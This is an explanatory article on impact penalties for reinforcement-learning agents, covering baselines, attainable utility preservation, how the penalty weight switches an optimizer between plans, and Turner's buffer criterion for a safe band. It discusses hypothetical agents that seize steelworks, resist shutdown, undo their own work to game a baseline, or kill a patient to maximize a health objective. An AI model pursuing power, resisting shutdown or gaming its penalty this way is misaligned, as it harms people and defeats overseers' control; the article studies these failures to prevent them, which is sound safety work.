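# Task performance and caution in impact-penalized agents: how strong should the penalty be?

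## What is an impact penalty, and what does its weight decide?

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI agent's reward that grows the more the agent changes the world. Researchers have studied impact penalties mainly in reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the highest score. The penalty weight sets how many points of reward the agent loses for each unit of impact. The agent becomes more cautious as the weight increases, and at a low weight it pursues its task with little regard for anything else.

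Designers add an impact penalty because reward functions leave things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The quickest route goes through a vase, and knocking it over doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot will probably do so. The designer could add a deduction for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. Leaving something out of a reward function effectively gives it a value of zero, so the agent will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain on the task.

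How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A weak AI with the goal "make paperclips", "filter spam" or "cure this person's cancer" will go about it roughly as people intend. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a very powerful one could instead seize the Earth's resources for paperclip production, shut down the internet, or kill the patient along with her tumour. Each is a catastrophic plan, meaning one that scores well on the stated task but is disastrous for people.

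Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this worry in a simple model. People in the model value various attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Their example is a recommender system whose users and owners care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take more effort and expense, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Total utility rises for a while, flattens and then falls, because the system keeps trading diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement long after this stops being worthwhile. The paper proves that any incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily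 worse off under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. The theorem concerns optimization that never stops, so it doesn't establish how soon the damage starts.

One remedy in the same model is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was, so that a gain on a suitably chosen objective is also a gain for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard to arrange, since the unmentioned attributes are presumably numerous and nobody has a list of them. An impact penalty is meant to approximate this condition without the list by penalizing change in general. Amodei and colleagues suggest that such a crude penalty might work because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want, so a disruption is more likely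 to hurt than to help.

### The objective and its three design choices

In its general form, the agent maximizes

$$\text{task reward} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{impact},$$

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the penalty weight. (Armstrong and Levinstein write it as μ, and other authors as β.) Impact is the distance between the actual state of the world and some comparison state. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accordingly divide the design problem into three choices: the comparison state, or baseline; the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the two states into a number; and the weight.

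*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses two examples to show why a designer might penalize harm instead of forbidding it. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and there is a vase on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule against irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted one. A penalty can prevent the agent from breaking the vase and still allow it to make the omelette.

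Suppose that walking round the vase loses the agent 1 point of task reward, while smashing it counts as 2 units of impact. The omelette is worth 50 points, and breaking the eggs counts as 5 units. At λ = 1, smashing the vase would save 1 point but incur a penalty of 2, so the agent walks round it. The penalty for the eggs is only 5 points, so the agent cooks the omelette. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for smashing the vase falls to 0.2 points, and the agent goes straight through it. At λ = 20, the penalty for the eggs rises to 100 points, and the agent doesn't make the omelette. Any weight between 0.5 and 10 gives the behaviour the designer wanted in both cases. This works only because of the sizes of the rewards and impacts, since the calculation doesn't include whether an impact was intended. It would fail for a side effect that earned a great deal of task reward.

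Choosing a baseline is hard because the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty can give the agent a reason to prevent those changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, and eating the sushi is an irreversible change. With the starting state as baseline, agents under two of the three deviation measures they tested took the sushi off the belt.

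The inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This removes that incentive but creates an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as impact at every later step. Many of the agents therefore collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalized once for each effect. To catch delayed effects, the designer then has to simulate some way into the future both from the action and from doing nothing.

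All of this assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but if an agent driving a car does nothing, the car will usually crash. Lindner and colleagues consider how to design safe baselines for such continuous-control tasks an open problem.

Deviation measures also have flaws. One natural measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state, reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues replace it with relative reachability, the average loss, over all possible states, in how easily the agent could reach them, so breaking more vases brings a larger penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and calculating how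 much switching on the AI changes the probabilities of their values.

Changing the penalty's weight, λ, cannot fix a poor measure of impact. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is oxygen or poison. It will choose a reaction that yields a lot of product and little waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release only harmless gas. A high λ makes the AI shut down the plant, while a low λ leaves the risk that it releases poison. The weight only sets how much the measured impact counts against task reward, and this measure does not distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste.

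### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact through what the agent could still achieve. Turner and colleagues give the agent, besides its task reward R, a set of N auxiliary reward functions. For each of these, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i, with later reward counting for slightly less, if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal perfectly from then on. Writing ∅ for the do-nothing action, the agent receives

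$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The numerator is the change in the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, and the denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of those goals. Breaking factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers intended but didn't specify. Turner said on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that the agent preserves its ability to do a range of things while possibly unaware of the true human goal. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble that goal, and as few as five random ones were enough in the gridworld experiments. The penalty treats gains in ability the same as losses because an agent that evades shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and the designers want to penalize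 that.

### From ordinary maximization to inaction

At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the agent simply maximizes the reward its designer specified. As λ grows, the penalty outweighs the reward for more and more actions, until only doing nothing is left. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study a generalization of AUP that replaces the auxiliary goals with the scores of arbitrary overseers. They prove that, under mild finiteness conditions, the agent always takes its baseline action once the weight is large enough.

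In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never completes its task if λ is above 1. Reaching the goal square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then achieve none of the auxiliary goals, so the numerator of the penalty equals the denominator and the penalty is exactly λ. The net reward for reaching the goal is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

A very high weight holds the agent to its baseline. With an inaction baseline, the agent does nothing, but with a starting-state baseline, it may work hard to stop other people from changing anything, which few people would consider cautious. A higher weight therefore makes the agent safer only if the baseline is safe.

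If task utility has no upper bound, enough paperclips may outweigh the penalty for any amount of impact, whatever the weight λ. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want task utility to have an upper bound that the agent can approach fairly easily, and the penalty to have no bound. Suppose task utility runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing has zero impact. Doing nothing then scores at least 0, and a plan can beat it only if its impact is below 1/λ. An agent that can get close to the maximum by modest means also has little to gain from drastic ones.

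If the penalty is unbounded, an agent that has already done great damage is still penalized for doing more. Not every proposed measure meets this requirement. One version of Armstrong and Levinstein's own many-variables measure is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. With such a measure, the limit of 1/λ excludes nothing unless λ is greater than 1.

### Why the designer cannot compute the weight

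The penalty weight λ must be low enough to permit useful work and high enough to prevent disaster. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, by setting λ to zero or making it so large that it rules everything out. Preventing disaster doesn't require preventing all harm. Turner's first write-up of AUP, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, describes a safe impact measure as one under which even arbitrarily intelligent agents with bad goals would do small bad things instead of big ones.

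Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the penalty's weight, λ, as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be misspecified. A designer who thinks the reward function covers nearly everything that matters can set the weight low, and one who suspects large omissions should set it high. This helps a designer decide whether to raise or lower the weight, but not what number to choose. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight can be read as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, and that it also has to convert units of impact into units of reward. Its value therefore depends on how the designer scored the task. If every task reward is multiplied by ten, λ must also rise tenfold to produce the same behaviour. Turner and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for completion in most tasks and used a default weight of 0.67, while Krakovna and colleagues gave a reward of 50 and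 tried weights from 0.1 to 300. These figures alone don't show which agents were more cautious.

The larger obstacle is that the designer does not know enough to compute the weight. Finding the lowest safe λ requires the task score and impact of every catastrophic plan open to the agent, including plans no one has thought of. A designer with that list could deduct points for each plan on it and would hardly need a general penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein similarly argue that people want low *negative* impact but cannot say in advance what the negative impacts are.

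Experimenters can tune the penalty's weight in a gridworld because they know what the designer truly prefers. Krakovna and colleagues encoded those preferences in a performance function hidden from the agent, then searched for the weight that gave the best performance for each penalty in each environment. Outside toy environments, designers don't have such a function. Seven years after *Conservative Agency*, Overman and Bayati still count the lack of a principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety among AUP's main limitations.

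## Which plans become optimal as the weight falls?

A perfect optimizer doesn't become bolder by degrees as a designer lowers λ. It keeps to one plan over a whole range of weights and then, at a particular value, switches to another. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, worked out which plans such an agent goes through and in what order. (TurnTrout is the name under which Alex Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, posts online.)

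Here, a plan is a complete course of action with a task score u and an impact I. For a reinforcement learner, the score is the total reward from following the plan from the start, with later reward counting slightly less. The impact is the total penalty over the same course, before the designer multiplies it by λ. The agent has finitely many plans, knows u and I for each, and picks the plan with the highest net score, u − λI. TurnTrout divides impact by a number R instead of multiplying it by λ, so R is 1/λ, and a larger R makes the agent less cautious.

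Suppose an agent that makes paperclips has four plans. Doing nothing scores 0 and has no impact. A modest plan, using up the wire already in the workshop, scores 0.4 and has an impact of 1. A good plan, ordering more wire and running the machines all day, scores 0.7 and has an impact of 2. A catastrophic plan, taking over every steelworks within reach, gets the maximum score of 1 and has an impact of 20. The net scores at five weights are:

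| λ | Nothing | Modest | Good | Catastrophe | Optimal plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −9 | Nothing |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −6 | Modest |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −1 | Good |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.6 | Good |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.8 | Catastrophe |

Doing nothing is optimal when λ is above 0.4, the modest plan between 0.4 and 0.3, the good plan between 0.3 and 1/60 (about 0.017), and the catastrophic plan below 1/60.

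### The switching rule

All three changes follow from one inequality. Let plan b have a higher score and a higher impact than plan a. The agent prefers b when $u_b - \lambda I_b > u_a - \lambda I_a$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda < \frac{u_b - u_a}{I_b - I_a}.$$

A higher-impact plan therefore beats a lower-impact one once λ falls below its extra score divided by its extra impact. The modest plan scores 0.4 more than doing nothing and has 1 unit more impact, so the agent adopts it below λ = 0.4. The good plan adds another 0.3 for 1 more unit, so the agent switches to it below 0.3. The catastrophic plan also adds 0.3, but for 18 more units, so the agent switches to it only below 1/60. The two plans being compared tie at each of these thresholds, and TurnTrout proves that plans with different scores or impacts can tie for best at only one weight.

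The rule has to compare a plan with whatever the agent would otherwise do. Compared with doing nothing, the catastrophe offers a score of 1 for 20 units of impact, so its net score is positive at any λ below 0.05. But the agent doesn't choose it until λ falls below 1/60, because above that weight the good plan has a higher net score. If the good plan were unavailable, the agent would switch from the modest plan to the catastrophe at 0.6/19, or about 0.032. If the modest plan were unavailable too, it would switch at 0.05. A designer can therefore use a lower weight on an agent with good harmless options than on one without them.

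For a longer list of plans, TurnTrout gives a procedure. It discards every plan that some other plan outscores without having more impact, then starts from the lowest-impact plan left. At each step, it calculates the weight at which each higher-scoring plan would overtake the current one and moves to the plan with the highest such weight. In the example, the weights calculated from doing nothing are 0.4 for the modest plan, 0.35 for the good one and 0.05 for the catastrophe, so the agent adopts the modest plan first. From the modest plan, the weights are 0.3 for the good plan and about 0.032 for the catastrophe, so the good plan is next. The amount of calculation grows with the square of the number of plans, and a realistic agent has an enormous number of them, so a designer can't expect to write out the whole sequence, although the results about its order still hold.

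### Why higher-impact plans come later and on worse terms

As λ falls, a perfect optimizer never switches to a plan with less impact. Any two plans with different impacts have at most one crossing point, with the higher-impact plan ahead only at lower weights. A plan is optimal where it beats all its rivals, which means below its crossing points with lower-impact plans and above its crossing points with higher-impact ones. These weights, if there are any, form one unbroken range, so each plan appears at most once in the sequence of optimal plans. Impact and score both rise along the sequence, since the agent has no reason to accept more impact for the same score or a lower one.

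A graph of net score against λ shows the same result. Each plan is a straight line that starts at its task score when λ is zero and falls by the plan's impact for each unit of λ. The catastrophe's line starts highest and falls fastest. At each weight, the agent chooses the plan whose line is highest. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the upper edge formed by these lines as piecewise linear and convex. The edge is made of straight pieces and flattens as λ rises and the agent moves to plans with less impact.

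TurnTrout illustrates the worsening terms with odd jobs, of which you can take only one. Mowing a lawn pays \$20 and takes an hour, a newspaper round pays \$45 and takes four hours, and tending a garden pays \$15 and takes an hour. Pay is the score, hours are the impact, and λ is the value you put on an hour of your time. Gardening is never optimal, because mowing pays more for the same hour. If you value your time at more than \$20 an hour, staying at home is optimal, and just below \$20, mowing is optimal.

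The newspaper round is a better choice than mowing only if you value your time at less than about \$8.33 an hour, because it takes three more hours and pays \$25 more. The round pays an average of \$11.25 an hour, but if you value your time at that rate, the round leaves you no better off than staying at home, while mowing leaves you \$8.75 better off.

TurnTrout proves that each move to a higher-scoring plan gains less score per unit of added impact than the move before it. The round's average of \$11.25 an hour combines \$20 for the hour that mowing would have taken with \$8.33 for each of the other three. Mowing pays more than the average, so the other hours must pay less. Similarly, any plan that the agent adopts before a higher-scoring one gives more score per unit of impact, so the score that the later plan adds must come at a lower rate. In the paperclip example, the agent gets 0.4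 points per unit of impact from the modest plan, 0.3 from moving up to the good plan and 1/60 from moving up to the catastrophe.

By another theorem, if two plans both appear in the sequence, the one that would overtake a given lower-impact plan at the higher weight comes first. Dividing each plan's score by its impact therefore puts the paperclip plans in the right order, though it gives the wrong switching points for the good plan and the catastrophe.

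### Plans the agent never chooses

Some plans are not optimal at any weight, even though no other plan matches their score with less impact. Suppose the paperclip agent has a fifth option, an ambitious plan to build a second workshop, with a score of 0.8 and an impact of 10. It scores higher than the good plan and has half the impact of the catastrophe. By the switching rule, it would overtake the good plan when λ falls to 0.1/8, or 0.0125, but the catastrophe overtakes the good plan earlier, at 1/60, or about 0.0167. At λ = 0.0125, the good and ambitious plans both have a net score of 0.675 and the catastrophe has 0.75, so a designer who lowers λ to get the second workshop would get the catastrophe.

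If we plot each plan's score against its impact, a plan can be optimal at some weight only if it lies on the upper concave envelope, the path of a string stretched over the top of the points from doing nothing to the catastrophe. This is because plans with equal net scores lie on a straight line with slope λ, and such a line, lowered from above, always meets a corner of the envelope before it reaches any point underneath. The envelope touches the modest and good plans but passes over the ambitious plan, since its height is 0.83 at an impact of 10. Its three straight segments have slopes of 0.4, 0.3 and 1/60, which are the switching points.

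If the ambitious plan scored 0.9, it would lie on the envelope. The agent would adopt it when λ fell to 0.025 and keep it until λ fell to 0.01, so the designer could lower λ further before the catastrophic plan became optimal.

The same gap affects any method that combines objectives using fixed weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with less of both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients, but there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) has a case with three decision rules, none of which dominates another. Weighting finds only two of them and misses the one that can yield the highest value. *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), which deals with scheduling computing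 work for drones, includes a short proof of the general result. The gap matters in practice there because the choices of where to send each computation are discrete and the propulsion power curve both falls and rises.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found the gap in trained agents. They used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine looks for treasure and receives a penalty of 1 for each move. More distant treasures are worth more. The version they used has ten undominated solutions, whose trade-offs between treasure and time curve so that a weighted sum favours the extremes. They trained agents at eleven evenly spaced weightings, from one extreme to the other, and averaged over ten trials. The agents found only two solutions, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. After discounting, the nearest gives 1 unit of treasure for 1 unit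 of time, and the most valuable gives 18.61 for 8.64. The switching rule therefore predicts a single switch between them, when the weight on time is about 2.3 times the weight on treasure. A learning method that keeps track of undominated options without using weights found nine of the ten.

Paperclip plans could have this shape too. If the modest plan scored only 0.04 and the good plan 0.09, the string would run straight from doing nothing to the catastrophe. The agent would switch from one to the other at λ = 0.05, and no weight would make it do useful work safely. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to produce extreme solutions, which makes them problematic when the shape of the trade-off isn't known beforehand. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, raise a similar worry that the change from "safe and ineffective"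 to "harmful and effective" may not be smooth under an impact penalty.

The shape of the envelope depends partly on the task. The useful plans lie on it only if modest means can achieve a large share of the possible score. Armstrong and Levinstein advise using a bounded task utility that the agent can approach fairly easily, which helps meet this condition.

Whether the good plan becomes optimal also depends on the size of the measured impacts. A measure can rank every plan correctly and still leave no range of weights over which the good plan is optimal. If the measure gave the catastrophe an impact of 3 instead of 20, the modest plan, the good plan and the catastrophe would all have a net score of 0.1 at λ = 0.3, and the catastrophe would win at any lower weight. The good plan would be optimal only at λ = 0.3, tied with the other two.

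Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent should perhaps take only actions on the efficient frontier, where any gain in value requires more impact. A perfect optimizer with a positive λ already meets this condition, because any plan with higher value and no more impact than the chosen one would also have had a higher net score. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, an older work in operations research, calls such multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution they produce is a true one, though they may not produce a solution to every problem. Every undominated plan is the best available under some cap on impact, but only those on the envelope are the best at some weight.

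An agent can fill the gaps by randomizing between plans, so theorists often treat them as harmless. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for agents judged by long-run average costs, every undominated outcome is a mixture of corner solutions, each of which is optimal at some set of positive weights. Randomizing works poorly, however, when one of the plans is catastrophic. An agent that carried out the catastrophic plan with probability 4/9 and the good plan otherwise would have an expected impact of 10 and an expected score of 0.83. That beats the ambitious plan, but nobody would accept a 44% chance of catastrophe in place of a second workshop. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* notes that randomizing can be unethical, for instance when choosing a patient's treatment.

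The gaps can also help the designer, since a perfect optimizer never chooses a catastrophic plan that lies beneath the envelope. If the plan with a score of 0.8 and an impact of 10 were a second catastrophe instead of a second workshop, adding it would not change which plan is optimal at any weight.

### Very high and very low weights

TurnTrout proves that, at a high enough weight, the agent picks the highest-scoring plan among those with the lowest impact, however high the other plans score. A plan with a score of 0 and an impact of 0.99 comes earlier in the sequence than one with a score of a billion and an impact of 1, although by the switching rule the agent prefers the first plan only when λ exceeds 100 billion.

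Doing nothing is usually the lowest-impact plan, but not always. If an impact measure misses all the harm a plan does and gives it an impact of zero, the plan has no penalty at any λ, so it beats doing nothing as long as it scores above zero on the task. Raising λ then makes matters worse, because the penalty rules out plans whose impact the measure detects and leaves the one whose harm it missed.

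With finitely many plans, the agent becomes a plain maximizer while λ is still positive. Below the last switching point, it chooses a plan with the highest possible task score, and the penalty only breaks ties in favour of less impact. In the paperclip example, the agent carries out the catastrophe at 0.01, at 0.001 and at zero, so keeping a small penalty in place gives the designer no partial protection.

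Donald Hobson, commenting on TurnTrout's post, objected that an AI might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. By the switching rule, doing nothing would beat such a plan only if λ were above 10⁹⁵⁰. TurnTrout replied that utility is bounded between 0 and 1. This reply holds only if the designer has bounded the task score, as Armstrong and Levinstein advise.

The last switch is harder to locate. TurnTrout shows that the agent must be a plain maximizer once λ is below the gap between the two highest scores, divided by the impact of the highest-scoring plan. For the four paperclip plans this gives 0.3/20, or 0.015, which is close to the true value of 1/60. In a realistic set of plans, the two highest scores could easily be within 10⁻⁷ of each other, and the formula would then give a weight too small to help a designer. Catastrophic plans with slightly lower scores could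 become optimal long before λ got that low.

The switching rule gives a more useful bound in the other direction. To be optimal, a catastrophic plan must beat every harmless plan the agent has, including any the designer already knows about. Suppose the designer knows of the good plan, knows that no score exceeds 1, and is confident that every catastrophe has an impact of at least 20. Then no catastrophic plan can be optimal at any λ above 0.3/18, whatever these plans are and however many exist. TurnTrout uses bounds of this kind to work out when useful plans become optimal well before catastrophic ones.

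## When is there a safe band between inaction and catastrophe?

The safe band is the range of weights at which a useful plan is optimal and no catastrophic plan is. In the paperclip example, it runs from λ = 0.4, where the agent starts to act, down to 1/60, where it takes over the steelworks. The band is this wide because the catastrophe has ten times the impact of the good plan and scores only 0.3 more. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, expects real tasks to have a similar gap in impact. If every catastrophe needs far more impact than a reasonable plan, useful plans will become optimal at much higher weights than catastrophic ones.

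In a simple case, the switching rule gives an exact test. Suppose doing nothing has no score and no impact, every other plan is either useful or catastrophic, and the catastrophic plans have the larger impacts. A safe band then exists if and only if some useful plan scores more per unit of impact than every catastrophic plan. The modest plan scores 0.4 points per unit and the catastrophe scores 0.05, so a safe band exists. Because scores have a maximum, a catastrophe with a large enough impact always scores less per unit than the useful plan.

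### The buffer criterion

A designer who doesn't know where the band is will want it to be wide. Turner measures the band's relative width with a buffer, b, where the upper end is at least 1 + b times the lower end. If b is 1, the agent is useful at some weight at least twice as high as any at which it would choose a catastrophe.

Turner's criterion guarantees a buffer from a few numbers:

- $u_{\text{lo}}$ and $u_{\text{hi}}$ are the scores of the worst and best plans that the designer would accept as reasonable.
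- $u_{\text{max}}$ is the highest score that any plan can have.
- $I_{\text{reas}}$ is the largest impact of any reasonable plan, leaving out plans that another plan outscores without having more impact.
- $I_{\text{cat}}$ is the smallest impact of any catastrophic plan.

The upper end of the guaranteed band comes from comparing the best reasonable plan with the plans that are not good enough. The best reasonable plan outscores each of them by more than $u_{\text{hi}} - u_{\text{lo}}$ and has at most $I_{\text{reas}}$ more impact, so by the switching rule it beats them all whenever λ is below $(u_{\text{hi}} - u_{\text{lo}})/I_{\text{reas}}$.

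The lower end comes from comparing catastrophes with reasonable plans. A catastrophe can score at most $u_{\text{max}} - u_{\text{lo}}$ more than a reasonable plan and has at least $I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{reas}}$ more impact. No catastrophe can be optimal while λ is above the first of these quantities divided by the second. Dividing the upper end by the lower end gives the criterion:

$$\left(\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{reas}}} - 1\right) \times \frac{u_{\text{hi}} - u_{\text{lo}}}{u_{\text{max}} - u_{\text{lo}}} \;\ge\; 1 + b.$$

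Turner also gives a simpler version for scores between 0 and 1. Above λ = 1/$I_{\text{cat}}$, even a catastrophe with a perfect score has a negative net score. Using this weight as the lower end gives

$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{reas}}} \times (u_{\text{hi}} - u_{\text{lo}}) \;\ge\; 1 + b.$$

Suppose every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in score. The simple version gives 1 + b = 10 × 0.3 = 3, so b is 2. If the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, the full version gives 1 + b = 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5. Turner calls this a buffer of 4.5, but the guaranteed buffer is b, which is 3.5. An exercise in the same post applies the formula correctly. With reasonable scores between 0.5 and 0.7, a buffer of 2.6 requires a tenfold impact ratio, which matches 1 + b = 9 × 0.2/0.5 = 3.6. The slip matters little to the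 argument, since Turner thinks even a buffer of 2 is probably more than a designer needs.

The paperclip plans happen to fit these figures, if the designer accepts both the modest plan and the good plan as reasonable. The criterion guarantees a band from 0.15 down to 1/30, a factor of 4.5. The true band runs from 0.4 down to 1/60, a factor of 24. The guaranteed band is narrower because the criterion assumes the worst case in each comparison. Comparing catastrophes with the best reasonable plan instead of the worst one, as in the earlier bound of 0.3/18, would widen the guaranteed band to a factor of 9.

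The criterion is much easier to apply than the full procedure for working out the sequence of optimal plans, because it doesn't require a list of the agent's plans or the score of any particular catastrophe. But $u_{\text{hi}}$ has to be the score of a plan the agent actually has. If the designer hopes for a harmless plan that scores 0.7 but the best one available scores 0.45, the upper end of the guaranteed band falls from 0.15 to 0.025. This is below the lower end of 1/30, so the criterion no longer guarantees a safe band.

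The required impact ratio also grows quickly when little of the task can be done harmlessly. If reasonable plans score between 0.02 and 0.05, the full criterion requires a ratio of 99 to guarantee a buffer of 2.

### Why catastrophes might need more impact

The criterion takes the impact ratio as given, so a designer needs a reason to believe the ratio is large. Turner's reason is the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that agents with badly specified goals tend to cause catastrophes because gaining power helps them achieve those goals. For example, a paperclip maximizer seizes steelworks and resists shutdown because it can make more paperclips that way, not because it is hostile to people.

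Controlling the world's steelworks would help with many of AUP's auxiliary goals, so gaining that control should bring a large penalty. Making one paperclip machine more efficient helps with very few goals besides making paperclips, so it should bring a small penalty. If catastrophes require ten times as much power as reasonable plans, and the penalty is proportional to power, then catastrophes will incur ten times the penalty.

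Turner accepts that this argument is informal, but he thinks reasoning informally about the right quantity is better than hoping that the penalty is severe enough. The argument concerns an idealized form of AUP that penalizes power in the everyday sense, and the formula with auxiliary goals may not match it. Turner has proved that optimal agents tend to seek power, but his theorems assume that the agent observes its whole environment, which real agents don't. He gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true, and idealized AUP an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if it is. Together these give about 60% for the whole argument, without accounting for any mismatch between idealized AUP and the formula.

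The conjecture also leaves out some harms. One of Turner's readers imagined an assistant with the job of keeping a person healthy, whose objective reaches its maximum if the person dies, because the dead can't fall ill. Killing the person wouldn't give the assistant more power, and other people would probably switch it off afterwards. Turner replied that this wasn't a catastrophe in his sense, since it didn't threaten humanity as a whole, though he agreed that the agent might still do bad things. A tenfold gap between reasonable plans and world takeover is therefore compatible with no gap at all between reasonable plans and a killing. (The version of AUP that also penalizes losses of ability would discourage the killing, if the assistant expected people to switch it off and doing nothing would have left it on.)

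The ratio could also be small because useful plans have large impacts. Other readers asked about an AI told to invent a better solar cell. It would have to learn materials science, which would help it with many other goals, and a successful invention would make its owner richer and more powerful. Turner answered that what matters is how much power a plan gains compared with the alternatives, and that the agent prefers plans that don't gain power unnecessarily. That explains which solar-cell plan the agent would favour, but it doesn't show that the best harmless plan has only a tenth of the impact of a catastrophe.

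The ratio must also hold for the catastrophe with the smallest measured impact. The agent looks for plans with high scores and low measured impacts, so it will tend to find any catastrophe whose impact the measure understates. A designer may be confident that a typical takeover would have an enormous impact and still have little idea how small a takeover's measured impact could be.

### An abrupt jump

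Five years before Turner's post, Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the safe band might be very narrow. They imagine a designer who lowers λ a million times without any effect, then at the next step skips the useful weights and reaches a dangerous one.

The paperclip example behaves like this if the catastrophe has a small enough impact. The table shows the effect of lowering that impact from 20 while the other plans stay the same. Its last two columns give the width of the band, which is the upper end divided by the lower end.

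| Catastrophe's impact | Weights at which a useful plan is optimal | True width | Width guaranteed by the full criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 to 0.017 | 24 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 to 0.0375 | 10.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 to 0.1 | 4 | None |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.3 | 1.3 | None |
| 2.5 | No band | None | None |

When the impact is 2.5 and λ is 0.4, doing nothing, the modest plan and the catastrophe all have a net score of zero. Doing nothing scores highest at any larger λ, and the catastrophe scores highest at any smaller λ.

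Armstrong and Levinstein don't describe a realistic task with this property. They argue that designers understand too little about the correct weight to rule it out. Turner's criterion shows what a designer would need to know to rule it out, but a band can exist even when the criterion isn't met. For example, when the catastrophe's impact is 5, the band spans a factor of 4, but the criterion guarantees nothing.

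Armstrong and Levinstein worry more that low impact may be incompatible with doing anything useful. If people can tell that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, which could affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. The AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact, so there would be no safe range for λ.

Suppose this publicity adds 40 units to the impact of every paperclip plan except doing nothing. The good plan now has an impact of 42 and the catastrophe 60, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to about 1.4. The difference is still 18, so the catastrophe still overtakes the good plan at a penalty strength of 1/60. But the good plan now beats doing nothing only below 0.7/42, which is also 1/60. As the penalty weakens, the agent therefore switches directly from doing nothing to the catastrophe, and it would do the same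 with any larger amount of publicity.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways to stop the penalty from counting effects that people want. They would put the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running. The box would also contain a substitute, such as a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages, to produce a message if the AI was off. A coherent message would then no longer reveal that the AI was on. However, the penalty would encourage the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more.

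The designers can get useful advice by restricting the comparison to worlds in which the advice turns out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock later outperforms all the others, the designers announce this. The penalty compares a world in which the AI picked the winner with one in which the random device did, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The AI incurs no penalty for picking well, but it still incurs one for anything else it changes. Under the buffer criterion, this reduces the impact of the useful plan without changing the impact of most catastrophes.

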